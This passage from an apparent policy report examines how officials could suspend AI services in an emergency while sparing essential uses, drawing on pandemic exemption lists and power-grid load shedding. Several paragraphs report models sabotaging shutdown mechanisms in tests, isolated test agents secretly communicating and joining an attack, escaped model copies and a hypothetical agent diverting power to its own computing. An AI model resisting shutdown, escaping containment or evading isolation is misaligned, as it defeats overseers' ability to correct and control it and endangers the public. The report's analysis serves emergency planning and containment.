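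In Pennsylvania, legislators and lobbyists sent the state 159 emails and seven text messages about roughly 157 businesses. The auditors checked the 77 cases in which a message came before a decision. They found all the final answers reasonable but thought the messages might have brought quicker ones. In six cases, someone wrote after the department had refused a business, and the department later reversed all six refusals, four within four days of the message. Many other businesses waited until early May for a correction. In a week-long AI shutdown, getting an answer a few days sooner could matter as much as getting a different answer.

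Lobbying does not always produce a bad decision. Fortune (2020) reported that a laundry company hired lobbyists at the end of March 2020 to win essential status, and that laundry workers then appeared on the federal list. Hospitals and care homes need clean sheets, and Pennsylvania officials had already reached the same conclusion when they let laundries reopen on March 21.

### How the lists grew through supply chains

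The first federal list left out coal mining. A trade group argued that coal power was "critical to supporting hospitals", and the government added coal, according to Fortune. The argument is reasonable, since hospitals need electricity and some power stations need coal. But mines also need machinery, and machine makers need steel, so a steelmaker could use the same reasoning to get on the list, and so could its suppliers.

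Pennsylvania's list grew quickly too. Its second version, two days after the first, allowed coal mining, logging and sawmills, partly to bring the state closer to the federal guidance. The third, three days later, added plywood makers and lumber wholesalers.

Italian law extended the exemption to suppliers, so each industry added to the official list could also exempt firms in many others. When the April decree added forestry, wood products and computers, the Prefettura di Mantova (2020), a provincial prefect's office, told firms that had already filed a notification to file another if they wanted to supply the newly listed industries.

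Such a list can grow quickly. Suppose a register starts with 100 essential uses, each with five suppliers that have five suppliers of their own. After two steps it has 3,100 entries. The real number would be smaller because many users share suppliers, but a shared supplier may also be the service that officials need to shut down. Suppose the company that sells emergency translation uses Larkfield's coding agent to maintain its software. The coding agent then supports emergency calls much as coal supports hospitals. If officials accept that argument, they will have to protect the agent that criminals are using to attack company networks.

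Officials could limit this growth by asking how soon the essential activity would fail without the supplier. Suppose a hospital keeps a 10-day supply of gloves, and the factory that makes them uses AI to plan production. The hospital would not run out during a seven-day suspension, even if the factory stopped. During a three-week suspension the hospital would need the factory, but the factory's use of AI would be essential only if staff could not plan production by hand. The same test would probably exclude the coding agent during a short suspension, unless the translation software needed an urgent repair that programmers could not make without the agent.

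### How an AI shutdown would differ

The pandemic lists are a useful guide to the administrative work of listing essential AI uses. As in the pandemic, officials would receive far more requests than they expect, from organisations they know little about. Many of these organisations would do both essential and non-essential work. Applicants would learn which words win approval, and suppliers would claim to be important because their customers are.

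The lists are a poorer guide to how much risk each exemption adds. Governments weighed the risk of infection against the loss of work, and they could reduce infections by closing many workplaces while leaving others open. Exempt businesses could also reduce their own risk by keeping people apart, and Pennsylvania asked applicants how they planned to protect their staff. An AI shutdown might work similarly if the danger came from a few criminal customers. But if the model were trying to escape human control, a single open connection might let it continue, and a hospital using that connection could do little to make it safe.

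Governments also had weeks to correct their pandemic lists. Pennsylvania allowed dentists to open at first, closed them on April 1 and let them reopen on May 8. A food truck owner who waited a month for permission lost a month's income, but an emergency call centre might need a correction within minutes. Officials would therefore have to find most of the mistakes in an AI register before a shutdown, perhaps by running exercises with the organisations on it.

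Violations were also easier to spot in 2020 than they would be in an AI shutdown. Pennsylvania withdrew one massage business's approval two days after a competitor complained that it was open, but people outside a bank can't see what it is using a protected AI connection for.

In 2020, a business with an exemption could usually decide for itself whether to open. An organisation that relies on AI also needs the developer, and often a cloud company, to keep the service running. Italian prefects could order a business to stay open if it provided something the public needed, but only two prefects told Luiss that they had used this power. Officials would probably need a similar power over AI developers much more often. Without it, being on the register would not help a hospital if the developer switched its model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

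## In what order to suspend services: lessons from planned power cuts

Even with a register of essential uses and the power to make developers follow it, officials would still have to decide which of the other services to stop first. Electricity companies plan for a similar problem. When a grid runs short of power, they cut off some customers to keep the whole grid from failing, a practice engineers call load shedding. They decide in advance who will lose power, in what order and for how long. In two emergencies that investigators have studied, in Britain in 2019 and in Texas in 2021, these plans had harmful side effects.

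### From shortage to power cut

At every moment, power stations must generate almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using. Engineers track the balance through the grid's frequency, which in Britain stays close to 50 hertz (cycles a second). The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and a large enough fall can shut down the whole grid. The system operator, which balances supply and demand across the country, pays generators and others to keep reserves ready. If the reserves run out, it has to reduce demand.

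In a sudden shortage, nobody has time to choose which customers to cut off, so equipment on the local networks detects the falling frequency and disconnects whole areas. England and Wales have nine stages of these automatic cuts, according to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by government, the regulator and industry. The first stage cuts 5 percent of demand when the frequency reaches 48.8 hertz. Further stages follow if it keeps falling, and at 47.8 hertz the total reaches 60 percent.

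In a slower shortage, the system operator tells local network companies how much demand to cut. These manual cuts can rotate, so one area gets its power back as another loses it. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) sets out the British rota, in which each local network has 18 blocks of customers, each with about 5 percent of demand. A block normally loses power for three hours at a time. If one emergency ends after block K, the next begins with block L. When the shortage continues day and night, a second rota concentrates each block's cuts on three days of the week.

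How much warning the operator has largely determines whether it can spare critical sites.

| Shortage | Who makes the cuts | Can they spare critical sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of generation | Automatic equipment | Only if the network company has left the whole area out |
| At least eight hours' warning | Network companies, on the system operator's instructions | Where reasonably practicable |
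| Days or weeks | Network companies, under a government direction | Yes, for as long as there is enough power |

The middle row is a recent improvement. *Code Administrator Consultation GC0161* (2023), from Britain's system operator, NESO, explained that the rules then barred network companies from protecting critical sites when the operator ordered a cut. A company that spared a hospital on the list could have broken the code. A related NESO proposal dealt with cuts of 20 to 40 percent of demand, which companies had to make too quickly to use the 18 blocks. Britain therefore had a list of critical sites that its engineers could not use in some emergencies. A register of AI uses would be just as useless if an order gave the developer too little time to apply it, and in June 2026 Anthropic had 90 minutes.

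### How a British site qualifies for protection

A site must pass two tests to join the Protected Sites List. The first is whether it provides a listed service in one of four tiers:

- Tier 0 is energy infrastructure that the power system itself needs.
- Tier 1 is sites where a power cut would soon endanger lives, such as major hospitals with emergency departments.
- Tier 2 is sites whose loss would seriously harm public health, essential services or national security. It includes ambulance control centres, drinking water plants and data centres that are vital to essential services.
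- Tier 3 is factories where repeated cuts would cause damage worth at least 10 percent of the site's fixed assets, or where restarting would take more than 12 hours.

The second test keeps the list manageable. A site normally has to show that it cannot install a standby generator or cannot do its essential work on one, although sites in the top two tiers may be exempt. It also needs its own electrical connection, or a shared one that supplies few other customers. If a hospital shares a circuit with 3,000 homes, the network company cannot protect the hospital without protecting the homes too. The company can tell the hospital to pay for a separate connection or a generator. A call centre that reaches an AI model through the same access key as hundreds of hotels has the same problem, but a separate key would probably cost far less than a cable.

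A government department must sponsor applications from sites in tiers 1 and 2, and a factory applying for tier 3 must supply an independent assessment of the damage. Every two years the network company asks each site to confirm that it still qualifies, and removes any site that does not.

During an emergency, protected sites must cut their electricity use to what their critical function requires, as far as is reasonably practicable, and keep records that officials can inspect. A similar rule for AI would let a bank keep its fraud screening but require it to switch off its marketing chatbot. Officials could use the developer's logs to help check that the bank had complied.

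The British list leaves out most individuals, however vulnerable. National Grid, which runs some of the local networks, keeps a Priority Services Register of customers who may need extra help, but tells them they would still be part of the rota. People who depend on medical equipment at home need their own plan for a power cut. Texas, by contrast, counts customers with life-sustaining equipment at home among its critical loads.

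### The British power cut of August 9, 2019

At 4:52 p.m. on Friday, 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in Cambridgeshire. An offshore wind farm, part of a gas-fired power station and many small generators stopped supplying power almost at once. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts, but the system operator held reserves for a loss of only 1,000, according to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the British energy regulator. About a minute later more generators failed, and the frequency fell below 48.8 hertz. The first stage of automatic disconnection then cut off 1.15 million customers, all of whom had power again within 45 minutes.

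The customers included Newcastle Airport, two hospitals and some water pumping stations. The airport was not a protected site at the time, according to TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*. It later applied for and received that status, which was also meant to exempt it from automatic cuts. But network companies had no duty to spare essential services from automatic cuts, and the industry had no agreed definition of an essential service. Ofgem found that sparing a single site was generally unfeasible because the equipment disconnects areas. It expected the companies to think harder about which areas to cut first.

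A site's own backup power mattered more than its place on any list. Both hospitals switched to their generators, but the pumping stations' backup power did not start automatically, and several thousand customers had problems with their water.

The cuts also reduced the load on the national grid by less than planned. They disconnected 892 megawatts of demand, but the load fell by only 350, probably because about 550 megawatts of small local generators went offline at the same time. Some of the customers who lost power were supplying emergency reserves to the grid. Suspending an AI service could backfire in a similar way. If officials stopped Larkfield's coding agent, they would cut off both the criminals and the security teams using it to repair the networks under attack.

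### Texas in February 2021

In February 2021 extreme cold disabled much of the Texas power supply. An average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half of the state's record winter demand, was unavailable for more than two days, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets grid reliability standards. The Texas grid operator ordered a first cut of 1,000 megawatts at 1:20 a.m. on February 15. By 7 p.m. it needed to cut 20,000, and the cuts continued for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

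Some of the cuts made the shortage worse. Many Texas power stations burn natural gas, and the wells and processing plants that supply it need electricity. A gas facility counted as critical only if it notified its electricity company, and the grid operator had no other way to learn that a power station might depend on it. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), which presented the preliminary findings, reports that most of the production and processing facilities investigators surveyed lacked critical status. Network companies therefore cut power to facilities whose gas the power stations needed.

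The missing registrations were only a partial cause. Sixty percent of the gas-fired generating units that ran short of fuel had already had trouble by February 14, before any deliberate cuts. Frozen equipment also caused more generator failures than fuel problems did. Investigators could not tell how many gas facilities had lost power because of the deliberate cuts, since the storm was also bringing down power lines.

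Texas has since changed its registration rules, although some gas companies initially opted out of critical status. An AI register that relied on companies to volunteer would probably have similar gaps. The company that supplies Larkfield's translation product sells mostly to hotels and might never think of itself as part of the emergency services.

### What happens when officials protect too many users

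Texas also had trouble rotating the cuts. On February 15 and 16 operators had to cut between 14 and 28 percent of the state's peak demand. They also had to keep circuits carrying at least another 25 percent on, so that automatic equipment could cut them if the frequency collapsed. Critical circuits had to stay on too. That left few circuits to rotate, so operators used some of the automatic ones for manual cuts, which weakened the grid's last defence.

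The share of the day that an unprotected customer spends without power equals the share of demand that operators must cut, divided by the share available for rotating cuts. The table uses the highest Texas figure, a cut of 28 percent, and sets aside 25 percent of demand for automatic cuts. The shares of protected demand are invented.

| Demand protected as critical | Demand that can take turns | Hours without power per day |
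|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 10.3 |
| 30% | 45% | 14.9 |
| 47% | 28% | 24 |

At 47 percent, the unprotected customers have no power at all. To cut more than that, operators would have to disconnect either protected customers or the circuits they were reserving for automatic cuts.

An AI register would have a similar limit. If the protected uses carried 30 percent of the risk, officials could remove at most 70 percent of the risk without breaking their promise to those users. Rotating the suspensions would rarely help, because criminals who lost a coding agent for three hours could wait. Rotation would be more useful for sharing a scarce fallback. If ten banks had to share a rival model that could serve only two at a time, each could use it for almost five hours a day and hold suspicious payments until its turn.

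### Cutting large new customers first

In 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which makes it easier to cut power to large new customers, including data centres. It generally covers sites that use at least 75 megawatts and connect after the end of 2025. These sites must have equipment that lets the network company cut their demand during load shedding, unless they are critical industrial or gas facilities. Switching off one 350-megawatt data centre would relieve the grid as much as all the automatic cuts in Britain in August 2019, without cutting off any homes.

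The law sorts customers mainly by size and date of connection, so it does not distinguish between the services inside a data centre. If Larkfield ran its model in a new Texas data centre, a power shortage could stop emergency translation along with consumer chat. Larkfield would have to move the call centre's requests to another site beforehand, or at least be ready to do so within minutes.

The more useful idea for AI is to agree on interruptions before a customer signs up. Larkfield could offer its coding agent on the condition that it may suspend that service before others in an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers write their right to restrict access into contracts. A software company that had signed such a contract would find it harder to argue for an exemption during the emergency.

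### Deployment corrections and the order of suspension

In 2023, when few organisations depended on frontier models for critical work, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a set of "deployment corrections", several of which could keep an essential use running in a reduced form. A developer could limit how much text the model handles at once, stop it from setting its own subtasks, or replace it with a narrow version for one application. Larkfield could give the call centre a version that only translates, which would be of little use to a criminal who took over the account.

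Their framework has four phases: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. During preparation, the developer decides what will trigger a restriction and agrees on fallbacks with its customers. Triggers can be automatic for failures that happen too fast for people to respond, but a person has to decide when monitoring has missed the problem or the choice requires careful thought. Power companies make a similar distinction between automatic cuts and those that people decide on. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on the framework, adds that the measures depend on set thresholds and continuous monitoring.

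*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese guidelines from September 2025 that define four severity levels for generative AI incidents. Such levels could work like the frequency thresholds on the British grid, with a more severe incident requiring officials to remove a larger share of the risk. Officials would still need to know which users to suspend first, and the deployment corrections framework has no general rule for that.

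### Ranking uses by the cost of removing risk

One possible rule is to begin with the uses that remove the most risk for the least harm. Officials would estimate how much the public would lose each day if a use stopped, and what share of the risk from the incident would disappear with it. They would then divide the first number by the second:

**Cost of removing risk = daily interruption loss ÷ share of risk removed**

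Officials first stop the use with the lowest result, then continue down the list until they have removed enough risk. The figures for Larkfield's five uses are invented.

| Order | Use | Daily loss | Share of risk removed | Loss per percentage point | Total risk removed so far | Total daily loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consumer chat | $2m | 40% | $0.05m | 40% | $2m |
| 2 | Coding agent | $12m | 40% | $0.30m | 80% | $14m |
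| 3 | Grid planning | $6m | 5% | $1.20m | 85% | $20m |
| 4 | Fraud screening | $15m | 12% | $1.25m | 97% | $35m |
| 5 | Emergency-call translation | $20m | 3% | $6.67m | 100% | $55m |

Stopping the first two services removes 80 percent of the risk and costs $14 million a day. Removing the other 20 percent would cost another $41 million a day. If officials had considered only losses, they would have stopped grid planning before the coding agent, because interrupting grid planning costs half as much. Reaching the same target would then have cost $20 million a day, though it would have removed 85 percent of the risk.

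Following the ranking can cost more than necessary. Suppose officials must remove at least 90 percent of the risk. Working down the table, they would stop the first four uses at a cost of $35 million a day. But if they left grid planning on and stopped only chat, the coding agent and fraud screening, they would remove 92 percent of the risk for $29 million a day. Before issuing an order, officials should check whether stopping a use lower in the table has made an earlier stop unnecessary.

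They can also rank partial restrictions alongside full suspensions. Suppose taking away the coding agent's permission to run code would remove 30 of its 40 percentage points of risk and cost $4 million a day. Doing this and stopping chat would together remove 70 percent of the risk for $6 million a day. Suspending the rest of the agent would remove the agent's last 10 points for another $8 million a day, or $0.8 million a point, so it would still come before suspending grid planning.

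Officials could restore services in roughly the reverse order, starting with emergency translation, once they knew each was safe to reopen. The timing would need central control. In August 2019, two British network companies reconnected customers before the system operator told them to, which Ofgem thought could have jeopardised the recovery. The companies agreed to pay £1.5 million. A cloud company that restored a model too early could similarly give attackers a way back in.

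None of this helps if a single open connection is enough to maintain the full danger, because a partial suspension would then remove no risk.

### Why the figures are hard to estimate

The $20 million figure for emergency translation includes a dollar value placed on lives, so a government that used a lower value might stop the service earlier. Officials could avoid relying on that value by first applying the minimum severity score and then ranking only the uses that fall below it. They would stop uses that meet the minimum only if stopping all the others did not remove enough risk.

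A daily figure also doesn't show how losses grow during a long suspension, or that some continue after the service returns. During the 45-minute power cut in 2019, an oil refinery's safety systems shut it down, and the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee reported that the refinery took several weeks to resume full operations. Multiplying a daily loss by the length of the outage would have missed nearly all of the refinery's loss.

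Another surprise was that the fall in frequency shut down 29 trains, although the tracks they were using still had power. The train company's technicians had to restart 22 of them, and the disruption led to 371 cancelled services. An estimate that counted only the customers on the disconnected circuits would have left out the trains.

The share of risk is probably even harder to estimate. O'Brien and colleagues warn that developers may have more monitoring data than they can handle, that alarms can be false or fail to sound, and that skilled attackers may avoid detection. A developer might trace 40 percent of the known attacks to its coding agent without knowing how many it had missed.

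The shares also change when officials suspend a service, because criminals can move elsewhere. If Larkfield suspended only the coding agent and half of the criminals' activity moved to consumer chat, the suspension would remove 20 percentage points of risk instead of 40, and the cost would double to $0.6 million a point. If Larkfield suspended both services and a quarter of the activity moved to stolen bank accounts, it would remove 60 percent of the risk instead of 80, still at $14 million a day.

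A different incident could change the order. Suppose attackers took over the call centre's account, so that translation carried half of the risk and the other four uses shared the rest in the same proportions as before. Suspending translation would then cost $0.4 million a point and come second, ahead of the coding agent at about $0.58 million. Officials can therefore estimate the losses before an emergency, but they have to estimate the risk again when one begins.

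Rough estimates may still be good enough for the first decisions. In the original table, stopping the coding agent would cost as much per point as stopping grid planning only if its daily loss were four times as high, at $48 million. Grid planning and fraud screening are close enough that they would change places if the loss from stopping fraud screening were $14 million instead of $15 million. Officials could act quickly on the first two steps and use the time to improve their estimates for the next two.

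### When one use depends on another

The formula treats each use as independent of the others. In Texas, a gas plant might have looked like an ordinary industrial customer whose owner would lose some income during a power cut, but it mattered more because power stations burned its gas to supply homes with electricity.

Grid planning could be the equivalent for Larkfield. If a long suspension delayed repairs and caused a blackout, emergency translation at the call centre and fraud screening at the bank would stop too. The daily loss from suspending grid planning would then rise from $6 million to $41 million. The blackout would not remove any more of the risk, because a criminal with the bank's stolen access key could be anywhere. Suspending grid planning would therefore cost $8.2 million per point of risk removed, and it would move from third to last in the suspension order, behind emergency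 translation.

Different uses can also depend on the same fallback. If Larkfield stopped consumer chat, millions of people might switch to rival chatbots within the hour. If the bank's backup plan relied on one of those rivals, the bank might find no capacity left when officials suspended fraud screening the next day. The $15 million estimate would then be too low, even if it had been accurate before chat stopped. Before stopping chat, officials could ask rival developers to reserve some capacity for registered users.

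A dependency can change the cost of suspending a service without changing the order of suspension. If the translation software needed an urgent repair that only the coding agent could make, suspending the agent could cost $32 million a day, including the loss of translation. At $0.8 million a point, the agent would still come second. But officials could avoid most of the extra cost by letting the translation company's programmers keep one closely monitored account.

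To find these connections before an emergency, officials would have to ask each organisation which AI services it uses and which other services rely on it. The organisation may not know the full answer. A gas company can name the pipeline that takes its gas but may not know which power stations the pipeline supplies, so officials would need to combine answers from suppliers and the services that rely on them.

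## When an essential use should be stopped anyway

Disconnecting any customer from a power grid helps relieve a shortage, so engineers can spare a hospital and disconnect more homes instead. In an AI emergency, the danger may lie in the model the hospital uses. If so, officials could suspend every other customer and still leave the danger in place.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that switching off an AI system works if people can identify the dangerous activity in time, confine it to parts they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Essential uses make the last condition hard to meet. Officials deciding whether to exempt a hospital from a shutdown also need to know where the fault is.

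### Four kinds of emergency

The simplest emergency is misuse by accounts that the developer can identify. If criminals are breaking into company networks with a coding agent made by Larkfield, the invented developer, Larkfield can suspend their accounts and leave everyone else alone. Exempting the call centre adds almost no risk unless the criminals steal its access key. Larkfield could then cancel the key and issue a new one. That might take minutes if the call centre and its software supplier had practised it, but much longer if nobody knew where the supplier had stored the old key.

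Suppose someone publishes a prompt that gets Larkfield's model to write malicious software for any user. Suspending known criminals is no longer enough, because anyone could use the prompt. The U.S. government took roughly this view of the June 2026 jailbreak of Fable 5. Each exempt connection now carries some risk, which depends on how many people can reach the model through it and what they can ask. A general chatbot open to a bank's 5,000 employees is riskier than a fraud screen that accepts only payment records.

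Officials can lower that risk by limiting what an exempt user can do. Thapa and colleagues describe "bounded deployment", in which an AI system has narrow permissions, people approve its important actions, and operators can isolate it or restore an earlier version. A connection used only to translate emergency calls could meet this description.

Such limits may not stop a capable attacker. The 2023 deployment corrections framework describes a hypothetical case in which criminals use a leaked model to defeat the filters on another company's model and obtain dangerous biological information. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected but cuts them off too, because the attackers could break into their accounts and continue the attack through them. It gives safety-critical customers priority in switching to weaker systems or human operators.

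If the model behaves harmfully in every deployment, it harms essential users too. Suppose a faulty update makes Larkfield's model mistranslate one address in 20. At 100 calls a day, the call centre would send about five ambulances a day to the wrong place. Switching to interpreters would delay all 100 callers by several minutes. An exemption would spare callers the delay but put some of them in greater danger, and the call centre might not notice the errors for days.

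Deliberate deception would be even harder to detect. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. In a separate test using realistic, harmless situations, models resisted shutdown about 16 percent of the time. The experiments were artificial, and models often suspect they are being tested, so neither figure predicts how often models would resist shutdown in a hospital or bank.

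Perez also points out that a model only produces output, and that a separate program, with its own passwords and permissions, turns that output into action. A deceptive model therefore has fewer ways to cause harm if a call handler reads its translations than if it can change settings on an electricity network. Exempting the network's agent from the shutdown would be riskier, even if both uses were essential.

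The last case is a copy running on computers the developer does not control. Suspending Larkfield's customers would not affect the copy, so exempting the call centre would not make it harder to contain. Officials would still have to contain it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that they should target the infrastructure the copy depends on, and that its survival for a time is acceptable as long as it cannot operate freely. Like a power cut, targeting that infrastructure might also disconnect an essential use in the same data centre. Officials would also have to investigate how the copy escaped, because the original model might be able to escape the same way.

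It may take days to identify the kind of emergency. Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 breach without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own test agents four days later, according to Perez. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. Until OpenAI traced the attack, Hugging Face could not have known whether it was dealing with criminals, a faulty model or an escaped copy.

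### When to stop an essential use

Officials should stop a use when the harm they expect from keeping it on exceeds the loss from interrupting it:

**Share of risk × total expected harm per day > daily interruption loss**

Expected harm is the size of a possible disaster multiplied by its probability. If officials think there is a 1 percent chance each day of a disaster costing $50 billion, the expected harm is $500 million a day.

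In the invented Larkfield figures, interrupting emergency translation costs $20 million a day, and translation carries 3 percent of the risk. If total expected harm is $500 million a day, keeping translation on adds $15 million of that harm, so officials should leave it running. If the chance of disaster rose to 2 percent, translation's share would be $30 million, and they should stop it. The break-even point is a total expected harm of about $667 million a day, which is $20 million divided by 0.03.

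A good fallback lowers that threshold. If the call centre had interpreters on standby and stopping translation cost only $4 million a day, officials should stop it once total expected harm passed about $133 million. The same calculation gives a threshold for each of Larkfield's uses, and ranking the uses by threshold puts them in the same order as ranking them by the cost of removing risk.

| Use | Daily loss | Share of risk | Stop when total expected harm per day exceeds |
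|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | $2m | 40% | $5m |
| Coding agent | $12m | 40% | $30m |
| Grid planning | $6m | 5% | $120m |
| Fraud screening | $15m | 12% | $125m |
| Emergency translation, interpreters on standby | $4m | 3% | $133m |
| Emergency translation, no standby | $20m | 3% | $667m |

The thresholds are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. If translation carried 6 percent of the risk instead of 3, its threshold without standby interpreters would fall by half, to $333 million. The probability of a disaster that has never happened is even harder to estimate. Officials might reasonably stop a use below its threshold if they could reverse the interruption but not the disaster.

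They can also give users time to hand over their work. Perez compares AI agents with chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or toxic release operators are trying to prevent. A halted agent may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, which someone must find and cancel. If total expected harm were $1 billion a day, keeping translation on for another hour while interpreters took over would add about $1.25 million of expected harm.

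### When only a complete stop removes the risk

The calculation assumes that stopping a use removes its share of the risk. That would be wrong if a model were trying to copy itself to other computers and needed only one open connection. Suppose total expected harm is $60 million a day and stays there until Larkfield stops all five uses.

| Decision | Daily interruption loss | Remaining expected harm per day | Total |
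|---|---|---|---|
| Stop nothing | $0 | $60m | $60m |
| Stop chat and the coding agent | $14m | $60m | $74m |
| Stop everything except translation | $35m | $60m | $95m |
| Stop everything | $55m | $0 | $55m |

Keeping only translation running is the worst of these choices, because the public loses the other four services and the danger remains. Officials should stop everything once total expected harm exceeds $55 million a day, which is less than a tenth of translation's threshold in the earlier calculation. Having interpreters on standby would lower both the cost of a complete stop and the threshold to $39 million a day.

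Officials will rarely be certain that one connection is enough to sustain the danger. Suppose they have stopped the other four uses as a precaution and total expected harm is $100 million a day. If each use contributes a share of the risk, leaving translation on adds $3 million a day. If one connection is enough, it adds the full $100 million. With a 10 percent chance that one connection is enough, leaving translation on adds an average of $12.7 million, and it should stay on. Officials should stop it if they put that chance above about 17.5 percent. If interpreters are on standby, the threshold falls to about 1 percent.

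A nervous official could use such a low figure to justify cutting off everyone in almost any emergency. The limits Perez suggests for emergency orders to infrastructure companies would also be useful here. Each order should identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, give reasons, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary.

### What each fallback can replace

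One way to avoid the dilemma is to forbid any use that nobody could safely interrupt. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that AI deployments must never create dependencies that prevent an emergency shutdown. If one appears, the operator would have to restore the ability to shut the AI down before it takes any more safety-relevant actions.

A call centre without interpreters might then have to give up AI translation. That would be hard to defend in a region with no interpreters, because callers would lose help every day to guard against a rare shutdown. The proposal is more reasonable for uses that have a workable alternative, such as fraud screening at a bank that still has its older software.

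Each kind of fallback can fail in its own way.

| Fallback | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model from the same developer | Staff and software need few changes | It may have the same fault, or the order may cover it too |
| Another supplier's model | It does not depend on the original developer | It may share a cloud company or run out of capacity |
| Local model on the organisation's own computers | It can run when outside services stop | It may be less capable, and the organisation must maintain it |
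| Fixed rules | They are predictable and need no AI model | They miss cases that nobody anticipated |
| Manual work | It can continue without any AI | There may be too few staff, or they may be out of practice |

The choice of fallback depends on the kind of emergency. If criminals have misused a few accounts, an innocent organisation that loses service by mistake could use almost any of these fallbacks. After a jailbreak, an earlier model or a rival's may have the same weakness. If Anthropic was right that other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done, customers who switched to one of them did little to reduce the danger.

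An earlier model is most useful when a recent update caused the fault. If nobody knows the cause, fixed rules or manual work are safer. Larkfield's bank could go back to its older software and have staff check the payments it flags. During an attack by an escaped copy, the bank might prefer a fallback that doesn't depend on cloud services, since the copy could attack those too.

The fallback also has to last until normal service returns, which may be well after the AI stops. Perez describes a hypothetical agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power to its own computing, shutting down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take several days to regain capacity. In early September 2026, a bloom of cyanobacteria caused a similar loss of supply by shutting down most of Israel's desalination capacity.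 A water company with three days of stored water would run out if a two-day suspension led to a four-day restart.

### What happens when AI services fail

Ordinary outages provide some evidence about fallbacks, because users lose an AI service without warning. Ookla, whose Downdetector site collects user complaints, counted six days of high disruption on AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the same quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*.

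Part of that increase probably comes from growth in the number of users who can complain. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 and 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. ChatGPT had the most reports in one day, about 68,000 on December 2, 2025, but its typical daily number fell by almost half between April 2025 and April 2026.

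Many failures start outside the model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the main cause in services based on large language models. An earlier model would help little if it ran on the same failed infrastructure.

Recovery can cause further disruption. On July 23, 2026, failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI (2026). Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic then disrupted it again. The incident lasted nearly seven hours. An organisation that sent its staff home when service first returned would have needed them again.

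Switching suppliers can also fail. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) calculated from the companies' incident records that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, SpaceXAI's model, were all disrupted for the same 93 minutes on September 3, 2026. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a status log from Duke University's technology office, recorded problems with OpenAI's services that morning and then with Claude, so staff who had switched from one to the other could have lost both.

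OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic cited infrastructure problems, and SpaceXAI reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to "compute partners", presumably companies that rely on its hardware. None of the companies linked the three failures, so the overlap may have been a coincidence. An organisation should still ask where its fallback supplier runs its models, because two suppliers may use the same data centre.

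Ticong recommends testing a fallback by temporarily removing the main model from a task. Employees should be able to finish the task without asking for new access, rewriting their instructions or waiting for engineers. For a bank, the test should probably last several days. Outages usually end within hours, but Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks.

### When everyone switches at once

A fallback that works in a test may still fail in an emergency, when thousands of other organisations need it too. ChatGPT had a small overload on July 14, 2026, when a configuration change sent its web traffic to only part of the available capacity. OpenAI (2026) reported that requests failed or timed out for about 40 minutes, although the total number of users had not suddenly grown.

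The evidence that users leaving one service have overloaded another is weaker. In March 2026 Claude failed during a campaign encouraging people to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*. But tbreak (2026) reported that Anthropic had found problems with its login and front-end systems and had not published the exact cause. During an outage of ChatGPT and Claude in June 2024, the AI search service Perplexity also became unavailable and blamed a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*. On another occasion when Claude and ChatGPT had problems, Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence that people switching from Claude had caused the ChatGPT outage.

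An emergency suspension could produce a larger surge than any of these incidents, because it would last longer and might affect every customer at once. Larkfield's five uses generate about 24.2 million requests a day. Suppose half of them move to a rival that can handle only 3 million extra requests. If the rival chooses at random which new requests to answer, about three quarters of them will fail, including most of the bank's fraud checks.

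Emergency translation, fraud screening and grid planning together account for only 202,500 requests a day. The rival could serve all of them with about 7 percent of its spare capacity if it had agreed to put them first and had a way to recognise them. The bank and the two other organisations would also need working accounts before the emergency. Protecting a few essential uses from a surge takes much less capacity than providing a substitute for everyone.

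### Whether people can still do the work

Manual work avoids the surge, but people may have lost some of their skill. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The AI was a specialised image detector, not a frontier model. The doctors still did many examinations without it because it was switched on only on some days.

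Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before the centres introduced the AI with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the AI. The study covered 1,443 patients and 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

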